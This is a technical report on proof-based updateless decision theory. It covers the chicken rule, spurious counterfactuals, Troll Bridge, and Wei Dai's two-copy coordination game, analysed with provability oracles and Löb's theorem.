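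A rediscovery of the chicken rule in 2023 led to a similar design. For each action, the agent searches proofs in order of length until it finds one that either establishes the action's utility or refutes the action, and it takes any action that T refutes. If the shortest utility proof for an action has length n, a consistent T has no refutation of that action within n steps. A spurious proof could still occur, but it would have to be shorter than any refutation of the action.

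### Objections to the chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. His analysis still supports it. In his model, the agent can get the same protection by trying an artificial, infinite utility first for every action. If T refutes an action, it also proves that the action implies this utility, so the agent takes an action with such a proof, just as if it were playing chicken. When utilities have no upper limit, this is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the true utilities are.

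The rule does not carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by assuming it takes that action, so the expected utility is undefined if the probability of taking it is 0. The obvious counterpart of the rule is to immediately take any action to which the agent assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen notes that, in the framework he considers, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a number greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

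*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* raises a different worry, about an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. Brain scans might show that the agent will picture 5 without first showing that it will choose 5. If it chooses 10, it must also picture 10, which contradicts the scans. From that contradiction, the agent can prove that choosing 10 yields any utility at all. The agent never proved that it would not choose 10, so the rule seems not to apply. The same problem arises if the scans reveal what a perfect predictor will predict.

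This objection seems to fail against the oracle agent. If the scans and the link between picturing and choosing are available to T, then T also proves that the agent does not choose 10. The oracle reports this and the agent chooses 10, so T must have relied on a false statement. The objection is stronger against an agent that sees only some of the available proofs. Scott Garrabrant, replying to a comment on his post with abramdemski, warned that the rule was designed for a system that contains every consequence of what it proves. A prover that lacks some of these consequences might miss "I take 5" but find "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which is enough to complete the Löbian loop.

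An objection from 2013 showed that the order in which the agent checks its actions can also matter. Two players of the prisoner's dilemma both run the oracle algorithm, but the first checks for a refutation of defecting before one of cooperating, and the second does the reverse. T cannot prove its own consistency, so whatever it proves about the players must also hold if T is inconsistent. T would then prove everything, including a refutation of whichever action each player checks first, so each would take that action. The first player would defect and the second would cooperate, which gives them 3 and 0 with the payoffs used earlier. Therefore, 3 is the only utility T could prove for the first player's defecting, and 0 is the only one for the second player's cooperating.

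If T proved that defecting gives the first player a utility of 3, the first player would defect, and by soundness the second player would have to cooperate. But the second player would cooperate only if cooperating came first on its list, which is impossible because cooperating would give it 0 and defecting always gives at least 1. T therefore proves no utility for the first player's defecting, and the first player gives up. Each of these players would have cooperated with an exact copy of itself, but a seemingly arbitrary programming detail is enough to prevent cooperation here.

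### Troll Bridge

In the problems so far, the intended proofs exist, but the agent may find something else first. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a case where T has no proof that the good action is good. An agent can cross a bridge for a utility of 10 or stay put for 0. If the agent crosses and T is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10. T is in fact consistent, so crossing is safe.

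The agent crosses only if T proves that crossing implies 10 or 0. The proof in *Troll Bridge* starts from the supposition that T proves "crossing implies −10":

1. Suppose the agent crosses. According to its code, T must have proved that crossing implies 10 or 0.
2. T has then proved two different utilities for an action that the agent takes, so T is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.

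This shows that if T proves "crossing implies −10", then crossing does imply −10. T can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "crossing implies −10". The agent therefore never crosses, and the implication is true only for that reason, which makes the proof spurious.

The chicken rule does not help here. If the agent checks crossing first and crosses because of the rule, then T has proved that the agent does not cross. T can also verify that the agent does cross, so T is inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Lemma 2 does not help either, because it requires the true utility to be provable in T. The true utility of crossing depends on the consistency of T, which T cannot prove. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier formal argument with the same structure, in which the agent gets 0 if its theory is inconsistent.

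The penalty can also depend directly on what T proves about the agent. Suppose action 2 always yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 unless T proves that the agent will not take it, in which case it yields 0. An agent that tries utilities from best to worst, and takes the first action that provably yields the current one, returns action 2. The Löbian argument is almost the same. If T proves that action 1 implies 0, the agent could take action 1 only because T had also proved a higher utility for it. Together, the two proofs would show that the agent does not take action 1, so action 1 would yield 0. But T does not prove that the agent will not take action 1, so taking it would satisfy the condition for 10.

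It is less clear which step an agent should reject. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers letting the agent's beliefs follow logic more loosely, which can block the proof. He finds this unprincipled because an agent that reasoned better, with beliefs that followed logic more closely, would then choose worse.

### Other ways to keep actions open

Several proposals use randomness. If the agent has a small chance of taking each action, T cannot prove that it won't take a particular one. A commenter under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested using randomness only as an aid to proof, by supposing that every agent has a small, independent chance of being replaced by one that acts at random. Slepnev replied that the idea works in Newcomb's problem if the prediction and the action go wrong together, but that this is a strong assumption. He doubted that independent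 replacement would work.

In another objection from Garrabrant, two copies of an agent each face the 5-and-10 problem, and both get 0 if their choices differ. Suppose T proves that the other copy takes 5. Taking 10 then appears to lead to a mismatch and a utility of 0, even though T can also prove that the copies always match. If the agent responds to this conflict by falling back on 5, both copies take 5, so by Löb's theorem T does prove that the other copy takes 5. The commenter who had proposed the randomness replied that the other copy would be random as well, so T could prove only that the two would almost certainly agree. Garrabrant also pointed out that taking an action as a random experiment may have different consequences from taking it because it is best.

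Another suggestion was to rank the agent's beliefs by priority. To evaluate an action, the agent would assume that it takes that action, add its other beliefs one at a time, and drop any that lead to a contradiction. "I am the kind of program that takes 5" would have a low priority, so the agent would drop it when considering whether to take 10. Slepnev liked the idea but thought it left the hard part unsolved, since the agent would still have to separate facts about the world from facts about itself. According to *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the mistake is in the inference itself, and an agent should not infer an action's value from the fact that it would have chosen it.

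Functional decision theory, a later relative of UDT that also varies an algorithm's output, has the same problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* acknowledges that every known version needs an account of what would follow from a logically impossible premise. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) develops proof systems in which the permitted steps depend on how an assumption relates to the facts. Such a system might block the step from "agent() ≠ 2" to "agent() = 2 implies anything", though the paper is about inference in general, not agents' choices.

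In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that can change itself will keep its present properties. This is close to Benson-Tilsen's question about whether an agent would delete the chicken rule. Löb's theorem causes serious trouble for agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, so they study agents that maximise expected utility instead, including several versions of UDT.

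## A game in which two copies see different numbers

In the proof-search examples so far, the world program calls the agent without an input, so every call returns the same output. In the post that introduced UDT1.1, Dai presented a simple game in which the inputs differ and his original theory, UDT1, fails. The game has no predictor, and the failure doesn't depend on a spurious proof.

Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that its number is 1 and the other that its number is 2. Each copy then picks A or B without talking to the other. If the picks differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. As a world program:

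```
def world():
    if agent(1) != agent(2):
        return 10
    return 0
```

Here world() returns the amount that each copy gets. Both copies want this number to be as large as possible, so they have no conflict of interest. Two of the four policies win:

| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | world() |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | 0 |
| AB | A | B | 10 |
| BA | B | A | 10 |
| BB | B | B | 0 |

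A copy that sees 1 and returns A could be following AA, which is worth 0, or AB, which is worth 10. The code of world() does not determine which, so it does not assign a utility to the output A alone.

### Dai's argument

In worked examples, Dai often described UDT1 as finding the best policy and then returning the output that policy prescribes for the observation received, although his formal rule compares only outputs. He had assumed that the rule would still produce the best policy because it accounts for logical correlation, meaning that one copy's output can have consequences for another's. He gave up that assumption because of this game.

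His argument goes as follows:

1. A UDT1 agent that sees 1 values each output by its logical consequences, including its consequences for agent(2).
2. Suppose that A on 1 implies A on 2. By symmetry, B on 1 implies B on 2. The copies match either way, so both outputs are worth 0.
3. Suppose instead that A on 1 implies B on 2. By symmetry, B on 1 implies A on 2. Both outputs are then worth 10, so the agent is indifferent and might as well return A.
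4. The copy that sees 2 goes through the same reasoning and breaks the tie in the same way. It also returns A, and both copies get nothing.

If the agent assumes that the two copies give the same output, either output looks worth 0. If it assumes that they give different outputs, either looks worth 10. In both cases the outputs tie and the copies break the tie the same way, so the first assumption is true and the second is false. A more accurate mathematical intuition (the module that assigns probabilities to the consequences of an output) would therefore not help, because it would replace the agent's false belief that either output wins with a true belief that either output loses.

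Let q be the probability that the other copy returns B if this one returns A, and r the probability that the other copy returns A if this one returns B. Output A is then worth 10q and output B is worth 10r. As long as the symmetry holds, q equals r, so the agent faces a tie even if these probabilities are between 0 and 1.

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument rely on the symmetry between options A and B, and step 4 relies on the symmetry between the numbers 1 and 2. Both symmetries hold because swapping the options or the numbers throughout the world program leaves its result unchanged. Step 4 also assumes that the tie-breaking rule ignores the observation. A rule that favoured A on 1 and B on 2 would win, but it would already contain the winning policy, and nothing in UDT1 selects it over a rule that favours A on both.

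AA is an odd outcome because if one copy's output were fixed at A, the other could gain $10 by switching to B. Ordinary game theory would therefore not treat AA as stable. The UDT1 agent in Dai's argument doesn't make this comparison because it treats the other copy's output as tied to its own. The same reasoning leads copies to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but here it keeps them from coordinating on different outputs.

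Dai's repair, UDT1.1, chooses a whole policy before it uses the observation. Dai suspected that timeless decision theory, a related theory by Yudkowsky, has the same bug, but he did not know that theory well enough to be sure. He also suggested, more tentatively, that if logical correlation cannot always secure a good outcome for copies with the same preferences, it may not be enough to secure a fair one among agents with different preferences.

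### Are the numbers really symmetrical?

One reader rejected the appeal to symmetry because seeing 1 and seeing 2 are different situations. They are, and every winning policy depends on that difference, but Dai could find nothing in UDT1 that would make an agent use it. The agent knows its number, yet the reasoning in steps 2 and 3 is the same whichever number it has.

Nesov later raised a more technical objection, in a discussion under a post by Tyrrell McAllister. He proposed that each copy could choose its own output while treating the other copy as part of its environment. Dai answered that UDT1 already worked this way, and that he had abandoned it because of this game. Nesov then argued that Dai had wrongly assumed symmetry between A and B. Suppose agent(1) returns A. Then "agent(1) = B" is false and implies anything, so nobody can infer "B on 1 implies A on 2" from "A on 1 implies B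 on 2". The agent has only probabilities for such statements. These depend on what it can prove with limited resources, and they need not be symmetrical.

Dai replied that something in the algorithm would have to treat the two cases differently, and he saw no reason for UDT1 to assign them different probabilities. Nesov answered that 1 and 2 are different inputs, and that the asymmetry is hidden in the mathematical intuition, which the theory does not describe.

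Nesov seems right about the logic, since Dai's inference from one implication to the other is not valid. But asymmetry between the options is not enough to win the game. Each copy returns A if its q is larger than its r, so the copies win only if the module favours different options on the two observations. A module that slightly favours A on both is also asymmetrical, but then both copies return A and get nothing. Nesov's objection therefore shows that a UDT1 agent could win, but gives no reason to expect that it would.

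### The natural mapping

Several readers found the game easy. Mitchell Porter noticed that he had spontaneously paired 1 with A and 2 with B, presumably because A and B are the first and second letters of the alphabet. His copy would probably think of the same pairing, so he would pick A on 1 and expect his copy to pick B on 2. Another reader generalised this into a procedure in which each player sorts the player labels and the option labels alphabetically, and player n takes option n.

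Dai agreed that the right choice is easy to find, and his own post contained a method that solves the game. He was asking whether an agent can reach that choice "through consideration of logical correlation alone", not offering the game as a puzzle like Newcomb's problem. He also complained that people shown a decision problem tend to explain how they would decide, when the task is to design an algorithm that handles this problem and every other one it might face.

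A critic objected that Porter had explained his method as well as his answer, and did not see what "logical correlation" meant or why anyone should rely on it when the aim is to decide well. Dai's post does not define the term, so the complaint about it is fair. But Porter's method does not show that UDT1 works. The pairing "1 to A, 2 to B" is the policy AB, so Porter first chooses a policy and then looks up his own part of it, which is essentially Dai's repair.

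The method also relies on familiar labels. One reader asked what would happen if the options were a "blegg" and a "rube", two invented words, and Omega might list them in a different order for each copy. Sorting the labels alphabetically still works for copies with the same program, but players with different programs might sort them differently.

Another reader claimed that maximising expected utility solves the game if the agent tends to break ties as Porter did, and that an agent who lacked this tendency but expected such games would try to develop it. Someone replied that this sounded like a decision theory whose only instruction is to use the best decision theory. UDT1's formal rule does not provide the tendency, so something else must.

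### Flipping a coin

Readers also asked whether the copies could randomise. If each copy independently returns A with probability p, the outputs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is at most ½, when p = ½, so each copy gets at most $5 on average. That is better than UDT1's payoff of zero in Dai's argument, but only half of the $10 that AB or BA guarantees.

One reply pointed out that Omega has given each copy a unique number, and that a well-chosen deterministic rule can make better use of it. If the copy that sees 1 returns A with probability p₁ and the copy that sees 2 does so with probability p₂, their chance of winning is

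$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)$$

This reaches 1 at p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which is policy AB with no randomness left in it.

Letting the agent flip a coin does not reliably fix UDT1's problem either. Suppose the agent has a third option, which is to flip its own fair coin to choose between A and B. This option is worth $5 whatever the other copy does, since an independent coin differs from any given pick half the time. An agent that assumes the copies match values A and B at $0, so both copies flip and get $5 on average. But an agent that assumes they differ values A and B at $10, so it never uses the coin. Both copies then return A, as before, and get nothing.

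### A mathematical intuition that wins

McAllister thought that Nesov was right and that UDT1 could handle the game as it stood. He set out to show this by writing down a suitable mathematical intuition. The world program has four possible execution histories:

| History | agent(1) | agent(2) | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A | A | $0 |
| F | A | B | $10 |
| G | B | A | $10 |
| H | B | B | $0 |

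McAllister adds the two payments, so F and G each have a utility of 20. His function M gives each history a probability for a given observation and output, and that probability must be 0 if the history contradicts the output. For example, M(1, B, E) must be 0, because the copy that sees 1 returns A in history E.

Beyond this, the formal theory leaves M open. As McAllister observes in his write-up of UDT, not even the module's access to the source code of the world programs is part of the formalism. He could therefore choose these values:

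| Observation, output | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row of the comment as first posted mistakenly assigns probability 1 to H. Both copies return B in H, which cannot happen if the copy that sees 2 returns A. McAllister must have meant E, and an edited version of the comment has E. The error does not affect the agent's choice, since E and H are both worth 0.

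With these values, the copy that sees 1 expects A to lead to history F and a utility of 20, and B to lead to history H and a utility of 0, so it returns A. The copy that sees 2 expects a utility of 0 from A and 20 from B, so it returns B. The result is history F, and both copies get their $10.

McAllister added that the table makes sense in its own right. If somebody interfered with the first run to make it return B and changed nothing else, the second run would still return B. This gives history H, which matches the table.

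This is also a reason to doubt that the example answers Dai. Whatever this copy does, the other copy returns B in the first two rows and A in the last two. The module wins by treating the other copy's output as fixed, much as causal decision theory would. The example shows that a UDT1 agent can win, but not that it can win by reasoning from logical correlation, which is what Dai asked about.

Nesov complained instead that the example was cheating, because McAllister had chosen the winning policy first and then written a table to produce it. McAllister replied that he was offering an existence proof. He could build an agent with this module that would count as a UDT1 agent and would win. Where the module comes from was an open problem for both him and Dai.

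Nesov answered that the same method can "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice. To check this, we can keep the first two rows and change the last two so that M(2, A, G) = 1 and M(2, B, H) = 1. The copy that sees 2 now assumes that the other copy returns B, so it returns A. The copy that sees 1 still returns A, so both get nothing. The new table meets the same formal requirements as the old one, so we can learn little about UDT1 as a method of choosing from the existence of a winning table.

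### Criteria that do not mention the winning policy

McAllister then tried to reach a winning table without assuming which outputs win. He proposed three further conditions:

- *Binary:* the module is certain which history follows from each output.
- *Accuracy:* the agent gets the utility it expects from the output it returns.
- *Counterfactual accuracy:* if somebody changed one output and left the agent's output on the other observation alone, the resulting history would be the one that M gives for the changed output.

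Eight of the sixteen values of M are 0 because the history does not fit the output. For the copy that sees 1, this leaves two possible histories for each output, and so four possible pairs of beliefs about the other copy:

| What the other copy is taken to do | Result for the copy that sees 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Returns B regardless | Returns A | Passes; the policy is AB |
| Returns the opposite | Tie at 20 | Fails counterfactual accuracy |
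| Returns the same | Tie at 0 | Fails accuracy |
| Returns A regardless | Returns B | Passes; the policy is BA |

Given the output on 1, the conditions determine the rest of the table. If the copy that sees 1 returns A, the other copy's module must assign E to A and F to B, so the other copy returns B.

This is why the two middle cases fail. If the copy that sees 1 assumes the other returns the opposite, it faces a tie. If it breaks the tie with A, the other copy returns B. Changing the first output to B would then produce H, but M gives G, which violates counterfactual accuracy. If the copy that sees 1 instead assumes the other returns the same output, it faces a tie at 0. If it again chooses A, the other copy returns B, and the agent gets 20 instead of the 0 it expected, so its module was inaccurate. Both cases also fail if the copy breaks the tie with B.

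The two cases that fail are the two that Dai considered. McAllister therefore agrees with Dai that neither is right, but he finds two more cases, in which the other copy's output does not depend on this one's. Dai had excluded these by appealing to symmetry. The result is interesting because every table that satisfies the conditions wins, even though the conditions do not refer to the winning policies.

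The conditions do not determine which of the two remaining tables to use, but the copies must use the same one. If the copy that sees 1 used the AB table and the copy that sees 2 used the BA table, both would return A. McAllister suggested that the builder could pick a table with an alphabetical tie-breaker. This works because one builder writes the program that both copies run, but the builder is then choosing between AB and BA, so coordination again comes from a choice of policy.

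McAllister doubted that his conditions would suffice in general. He suspected that counterfactual accuracy would need a subtler replacement, and that in some other game it might rule out every UDT1 agent that wins. Nesov's version of Newcomb's problem, in which the prediction comes from an equivalent program called agent2(), seems to be such a game. If the agent takes one box, changing its output while leaving agent2() unchanged would give it both boxes with the million still inside, so counterfactual accuracy requires M to assign a value of 1,001,000 to taking both boxes. An agent with that module takes both boxes, so no agent that takes one box can meet the condition.

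Nesov was not persuaded by the new conditions either. He asked which of the surviving tables the agent would have, and why the module should be certain of it. If nothing in the problem favours AB over BA, he argued, a module with a correct model of the problem would be uncertain between them. To be certain, the module would have to infer the outcome logically, and he did not see how it could do so from the problem as stated. He allowed that it might have information that slightly favoured one of them, perhaps enough to decide the game.

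He also objected that a builder picks a general algorithm, not the values of M for a particular game. The algorithm receives world programs, possible histories and proposed outputs, and computes probabilities from them. Those probabilities may change as the algorithm gets more time. Any criteria for a good module should therefore apply to the algorithm in general.

McAllister replied that he had offered only some of the criteria a builder would need. He argued that any builder who added enough others to settle on one agent would still choose one that wins this game. By the end, the two largely agreed that a full solution within UDT1 would require a formal theory that leads a builder to choose a winning agent, though neither claimed to have such a theory.

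Nesov recognized that the game becomes simple from the standpoint of the agent before it receives a number, because there is then only one agent, and its choice of how to respond to each number controls both copies. He found it "far from clear" how one copy could control the other once they had seen different numbers. He still expected a solution that each copy could reach on its own, because two agents with nothing in common could face the same coordination problem without a shared starting point from which to choose a policy.

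## What the proof search finds in the two-copy game

Dai's argument about the two-copy game depends on an unspecified mathematical intuition, so it cannot settle what UDT1 would do there. With a proof search in place of the intuition, we can calculate the answer. In Slepnev's description, a UDT1 agent that receives observation x looks for proofs that if all its instances receiving x take a certain action, a certain utility follows. Only one copy receives the number 1 in Dai's game, so that copy looks for proofs of statements like this one:

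> agent(1) = A implies world() = 0.

T cannot prove this from the code of world() alone. The proof also requires showing what agent(2) returns if agent(1) returns A, and Slepnev saw no easy way to prove such statements. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* he had already warned that his method covers only an agent's reasoning about itself and would "fail miserably" if one agent used it to reason about another.

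If the agent has a provability oracle, the missing proof exists, but it leads both copies to a payoff of 0. The derivation below is original to this report, although several of its steps have published precedents.

### The oracle agent as UDT1

The oracle agent with the chicken rule needs two changes to run as UDT1. First, every statement it asks the oracle about now mentions agent(x), where x is the observation received. Second, if some action has no provable utility, the agent returns a fixed fallback action instead of giving up, so its output is always A or B. The rest is unchanged, and the chicken rule is still step 1. On both observations, the agent checks A before B, breaks ties in favour of A, and uses the same fallback. T is sound.

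T also has to prove more about the oracle than it did in Newcomb's problem, where it was enough that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Here one copy queries the oracle about agent(1) and the other about agent(2), so T can relate the answers only if it can prove that the oracle answers "yes" exactly when a proof exists. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains why this assumption is reasonable. Arithmetic can express that a program with an oracle returns a certain value, and Peano arithmetic can prove from the program's code which facts about provability would make it return that value.

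### Why the copies act alike

Let E be the statement "agent(1) = agent(2)". T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves E.
2. Then T refutes "agent(1) = A" exactly when it refutes "agent(2) = A", because E turns a proof about one copy into a proof about the other. The same holds for B. Both copies check A first, so if step 1 makes either copy act, both return the same action.
3. If step 1 does nothing, each action has at most one provable utility, because two different ones would refute the action. By E again, any utility that T proves for an action of one copy is also provable for the same action of the other.
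4. The copies therefore compare the same numbers and break ties the same way. If a number is missing for one copy, it is missing for both, and both return the fallback.
5. In every case, agent(1) = agent(2), so E is true.

This argument uses only the agent's code and elementary facts about proofs, so T can carry it out. Therefore T proves "if T proves E, then E", and by Löb's theorem T proves E.

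The last part of line 4 is unnecessary. Once T proves E, it can derive a utility for each action from the world program, so neither copy uses the fallback. The proof would hold even if the two copies had different fallbacks.

Nisan proved a similar result for agents written as formulas of arithmetic. Both players are the same formula, but each receives a different number identifying which player it is, much like agent(1) and agent(2). Peano arithmetic proves that they make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma. Nisan's original proof used Löb's theorem. Slepnev suggested that the theorem should be unnecessary for a properly defined agent, and Nisan later found a proof by cases. If Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the chicken rule makes both players defect. If it is consistent but becomes inconsistent when we add the axiom that it is consistent, the rule makes both cooperate. In the remaining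 case, the rule does nothing, and the players' searches lead them to the same move.

A proof by cases also works for E in Dai's game, but it requires a common fallback. This is because the proof doesn't suppose that T proves E, so it must cover searches that fail.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) applies the logic of provability to programs that can read each other's source code. Dai's game is simpler in one respect, since both copies run the same program and want the same thing, but they need to act differently from each other.

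### The best constant policy

Let u(a, b) be the payoff when the copy that sees 1 returns a and the copy that sees 2 returns b. From "agent(1) = a", T uses E to derive "agent(2) = a", and the world program then gives a payoff of u(a, a). So T proves

$$\text{agent}(1)=a\;\rightarrow\;\text{world}()=u(a,a)$$

for each action a, and the same with agent(2) in place of agent(1). Each copy therefore returns the action with the largest u(a, a). In other words, the agent finds the best constant policy, which is the best policy among those that return the same output on every observation.

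In Dai's game, u(A, A) and u(B, B) are both 0. The copies break the tie in favour of A, and each gets nothing.

If T is sound, it cannot also prove that A yields 10 or that B yields 10. As in Newcomb's problem, if T proved a second utility for an action, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take that action, which would trigger the chicken rule.

T even proves "world() = 0" without assuming anything about either output, because it follows from E and the world program. The agent's search is accurate, in that each action on its list has the utility the agent would get by taking it. But the comparison leaves out the winning policies AB and BA, because T has proved that the copies do not follow them.

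This corresponds to the case in Dai's informal argument where A on 1 implies A on 2. Dai wrote that this could not be the right answer, because it makes both copies choose the same option. But for this agent, the implication is a true theorem. The payoff of 0 is a reason to want a different agent, but it does not show an error in T.

The best constant policy is sometimes the best policy overall, as in a game described in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the opposite result, chooses differently. According to the article, UDT1 can end up with the $10, depending on its prior. The oracle agent avoids this when both copies use the same checking order, because T proves that their choices match and that $20 is therefore worth more.

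### Reversing one checking order

Suppose instead that when the observation is 2, the agent checks B before A, breaks ties in favour of B, and uses the opposite fallback. The two copies still run the same program, which now contains a line that reverses the order on observation 2.

Let D be the statement "agent(1) ≠ agent(2)", and suppose T proves D. With only two actions, D means that agent(1) = A exactly when agent(2) = B, and agent(1) = B exactly when agent(2) = A. Every fact that T proves about one copy's A is then also provable about the other copy's B:

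- If T refutes A for copy 1, it refutes B for copy 2. Each copy checks that action first, so copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.
- If T refutes only B for copy 1, it refutes only A for copy 2, and the copies return B and A.
- If T refutes nothing, copy 1's utility for A equals copy 2's utility for B, and copy 1's utility for B equals copy 2's utility for A. The copies pick opposite actions, and they do so in a tie as well, because they break ties in opposite directions. If a utility is missing, their fallbacks are also opposite.

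The copies differ in every case, so D is true. T can also prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem T proves D. Copy 1 now finds that A is worth u(A, B) and B is worth u(B, A), which are both 10 in Dai's game. Copy 1 breaks the tie by choosing A and copy 2 breaks it by choosing B, so each gets $10.

The programmer has changed which theorem T can prove, and therefore which pair of policies the agent compares, without making the agent better at reasoning about its copy. The agent compares AA with BB under the common order, and AB with BA under the reversed order. The same change makes the agent fail in LessWrong's coin game, where T would prove that the two choices differ and that either one is worth nothing.

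With more actions, the programmer has more conventions to choose from. Suppose there are three actions, and the agent checks them in the order A, B, C on observation 1 and B, C, A on observation 2. The same argument, which now pairs each action of copy 1 with the next letter for copy 2, shows that the agent compares the policies AB, BC and CA and ignores the other six.

UDT1 assigns one utility to each action, so it cannot compare more policies than there are actions. With two actions and ten observations, for example, it compares at most two of the 1,024 policies, and which ones it compares depends on a convention.

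### How an unused rule decides the result

The checking order matters a lot, even though step 1 never produces an action when T is sound. The reason is the same as for the two players in the prisoner's dilemma who checked their actions in different orders. Whatever T proves about the copies must also hold if T is inconsistent, and each copy would then return the action it checks first. Copies with a common order would match in that case, so T cannot prove that they differ, while copies with opposite orders would differ, so T cannot prove that they match.

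Comments under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* work out exactly when the chicken rule would trigger. T proves that the agent won't take the action it checks first only if T is inconsistent. If there are just two actions, T rules out the second action but not the first when T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. These conditions don't depend on the game or the observation, so if the rule triggers for one player, it triggers for every player with the same T.

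We can check both derivations by hand with a standard method from provability logic, the branch of logic that studies what formal systems can prove about provability. *From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to translate oracle agents into this logic, where we can calculate their outputs mechanically. For the agents here, the calculation proceeds in stages. At stage 0, every statement counts as proved. At each later stage, a statement counts as proved if it was true at all earlier stages. The outputs eventually stop changing, and these final outputs are the agent's real ones. T proves a statement about the outputs exactly when it is true at every stage.

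| Stage | Outputs with a common order | Payoff | Outputs with opposite orders | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, A | 0 | A, B | 10 |
| 1 | B, B | 0 | B, A | 10 |
| 2 and later | A, A | 0 | A, B | 10 |

At stage 0, T counts as refuting everything, so each copy returns the action it checks first. At stage 1, T counts as refuting the action each copy did not return at stage 0, so the chicken rule makes the copy return that action. By stage 2, each copy has returned both actions, so neither counts as refuted. Both actions have had the same payoff throughout, so the copies break the tie in their usual way. At every stage, the first pair of outputs matches and the second pair differs, as the derivations require.

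Now suppose the agent uses separate orders for the chicken rule and for ties. Both copies check A first in step 1, but copy 1 breaks ties with A and copy 2 with B. The outputs at stages 0, 1 and 2 are then A and A, B and B, and A and B. They match at stage 0 but differ at stage 2, so T proves neither E nor D. Copy 1's output A leads to a payoff of 0 at one stage and 10 at another, as does copy 2's output B, so neither output has a provable utility. From stage 3 on, both copies return the fallbacks the programmer gave them. They win if the fallbacks differ and lose otherwise.

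### The identifiability problem

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes a similar dependence on arbitrary conventions in superrationality, the view that players who reason identically should expect to make the same choice. Two players each pick heads or tails. In the correlation game, each gets one unit of utility if their picks match, and in the anti-correlation game, each gets one if their picks differ.

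A player facing an exact copy of itself expects their choices to match. In the correlation game, it can pick heads for some trivial reason, such as alphabetical order, and win. In the anti-correlation game, it can do no better than toss a coin, which wins half the time if the copies' coins are independent. If identical copies in identical surroundings also get identical coin tosses, the player always loses.

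Yet the games differ only in the labels on one player's options. If we swap "heads" and "tails" for one player, the anti-correlation game becomes the correlation game. Classical game theory treats the two as equivalent, while superrational reasoning does well in one and badly in the other. We have to use the labels to match one player's options to the other's, because the players being identical does not determine how their options correspond.

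For example, when both copies of the oracle agent check their options in the same order, T matches A with A and B with B. If we swap the labels of copy 2's options in the world program, so that matching outputs win, the same agent gets $10. It also gets $10 in the original game if we reverse copy 2's checking order.

Swapping the labels for both players at once is less serious. Unless the chicken rule applies, Nisan's agent cooperates if T proves that cooperating is better and defects otherwise, so it treats its two options differently. Nisan at first could only conjecture what two such agents would do in a prisoner's dilemma with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. A later proof showed that both agents still make the same move and get the better of the two matching outcomes, now by playing the move labelled "defect".

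One reply to the identifiability post suggested letting the players see their numbers, so that player 1 could take option 1 and player 2 option 2. The poster answered that twins who can see their numbers need not act alike in the prisoner's dilemma either. Both points apply to the oracle agent. The copies in Dai's game see their numbers, but an agent with a common checking order uses its number only to fill in the statements it asks about. If the programmer makes the checking order depend on the number, the agent can win Dai's game, but T then no longer proves that the copies match, and cooperation in the symmetric prisoner's dilemma depends on that proof.

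Another reader compared the two penny games to agreement and symmetry-breaking, which computer scientists treat as separate problems for networks of machines running the same program. Machines that can communicate can break the symmetry if each tosses a coin n times and they exchange the results, which differ with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The author did not think this would help exact copies, because each would receive the same results it sent. Dai's game also rules out communication.

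### Without an oracle

These results assume that both copies have an oracle and run identical code. They also assume that the code uses the observation only as a name in the statements it searches for, apart from any order reversal the programmer adds. Without the oracle, the copies must find the proofs themselves within a length limit, and the argument for E becomes less secure. By line 2, a proof about one copy can be turned into a proof about the other, but the new proof is slightly longer. If the original only just fits under the limit, one copy may find its proof while the other misses the corresponding one.

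Löb's theorem can still work when proof length is limited. *AI cooperation in practice*, by Slepnev (writing as Cousin it), analysed two programs in a prisoner's dilemma that each search for a proof that both return the same value. A program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Slepnev followed the proof of Löb's theorem but put a length limit on each step, allowing longer proofs at later steps, and concluded that both programs find the proof and cooperate. They may use different proof systems and limits, provided both are strong enough.

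That result does not transfer directly to UDT1. Each of Slepnev's programs needs to find just one proof, so a large limit is enough. UDT1 compares utilities for all its actions, so to show that two such agents match, T also has to prove which proofs each of them fails to find.

The required limit on proof length is also far beyond any real computer. In the discussion under *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev guessed that the proof for his two programs would have a length of about 10,000, which means trying some 2^10,000 candidates. Another reader estimated that a home computer could manage a limit of about 50, and a computer the size of the universe about 500.

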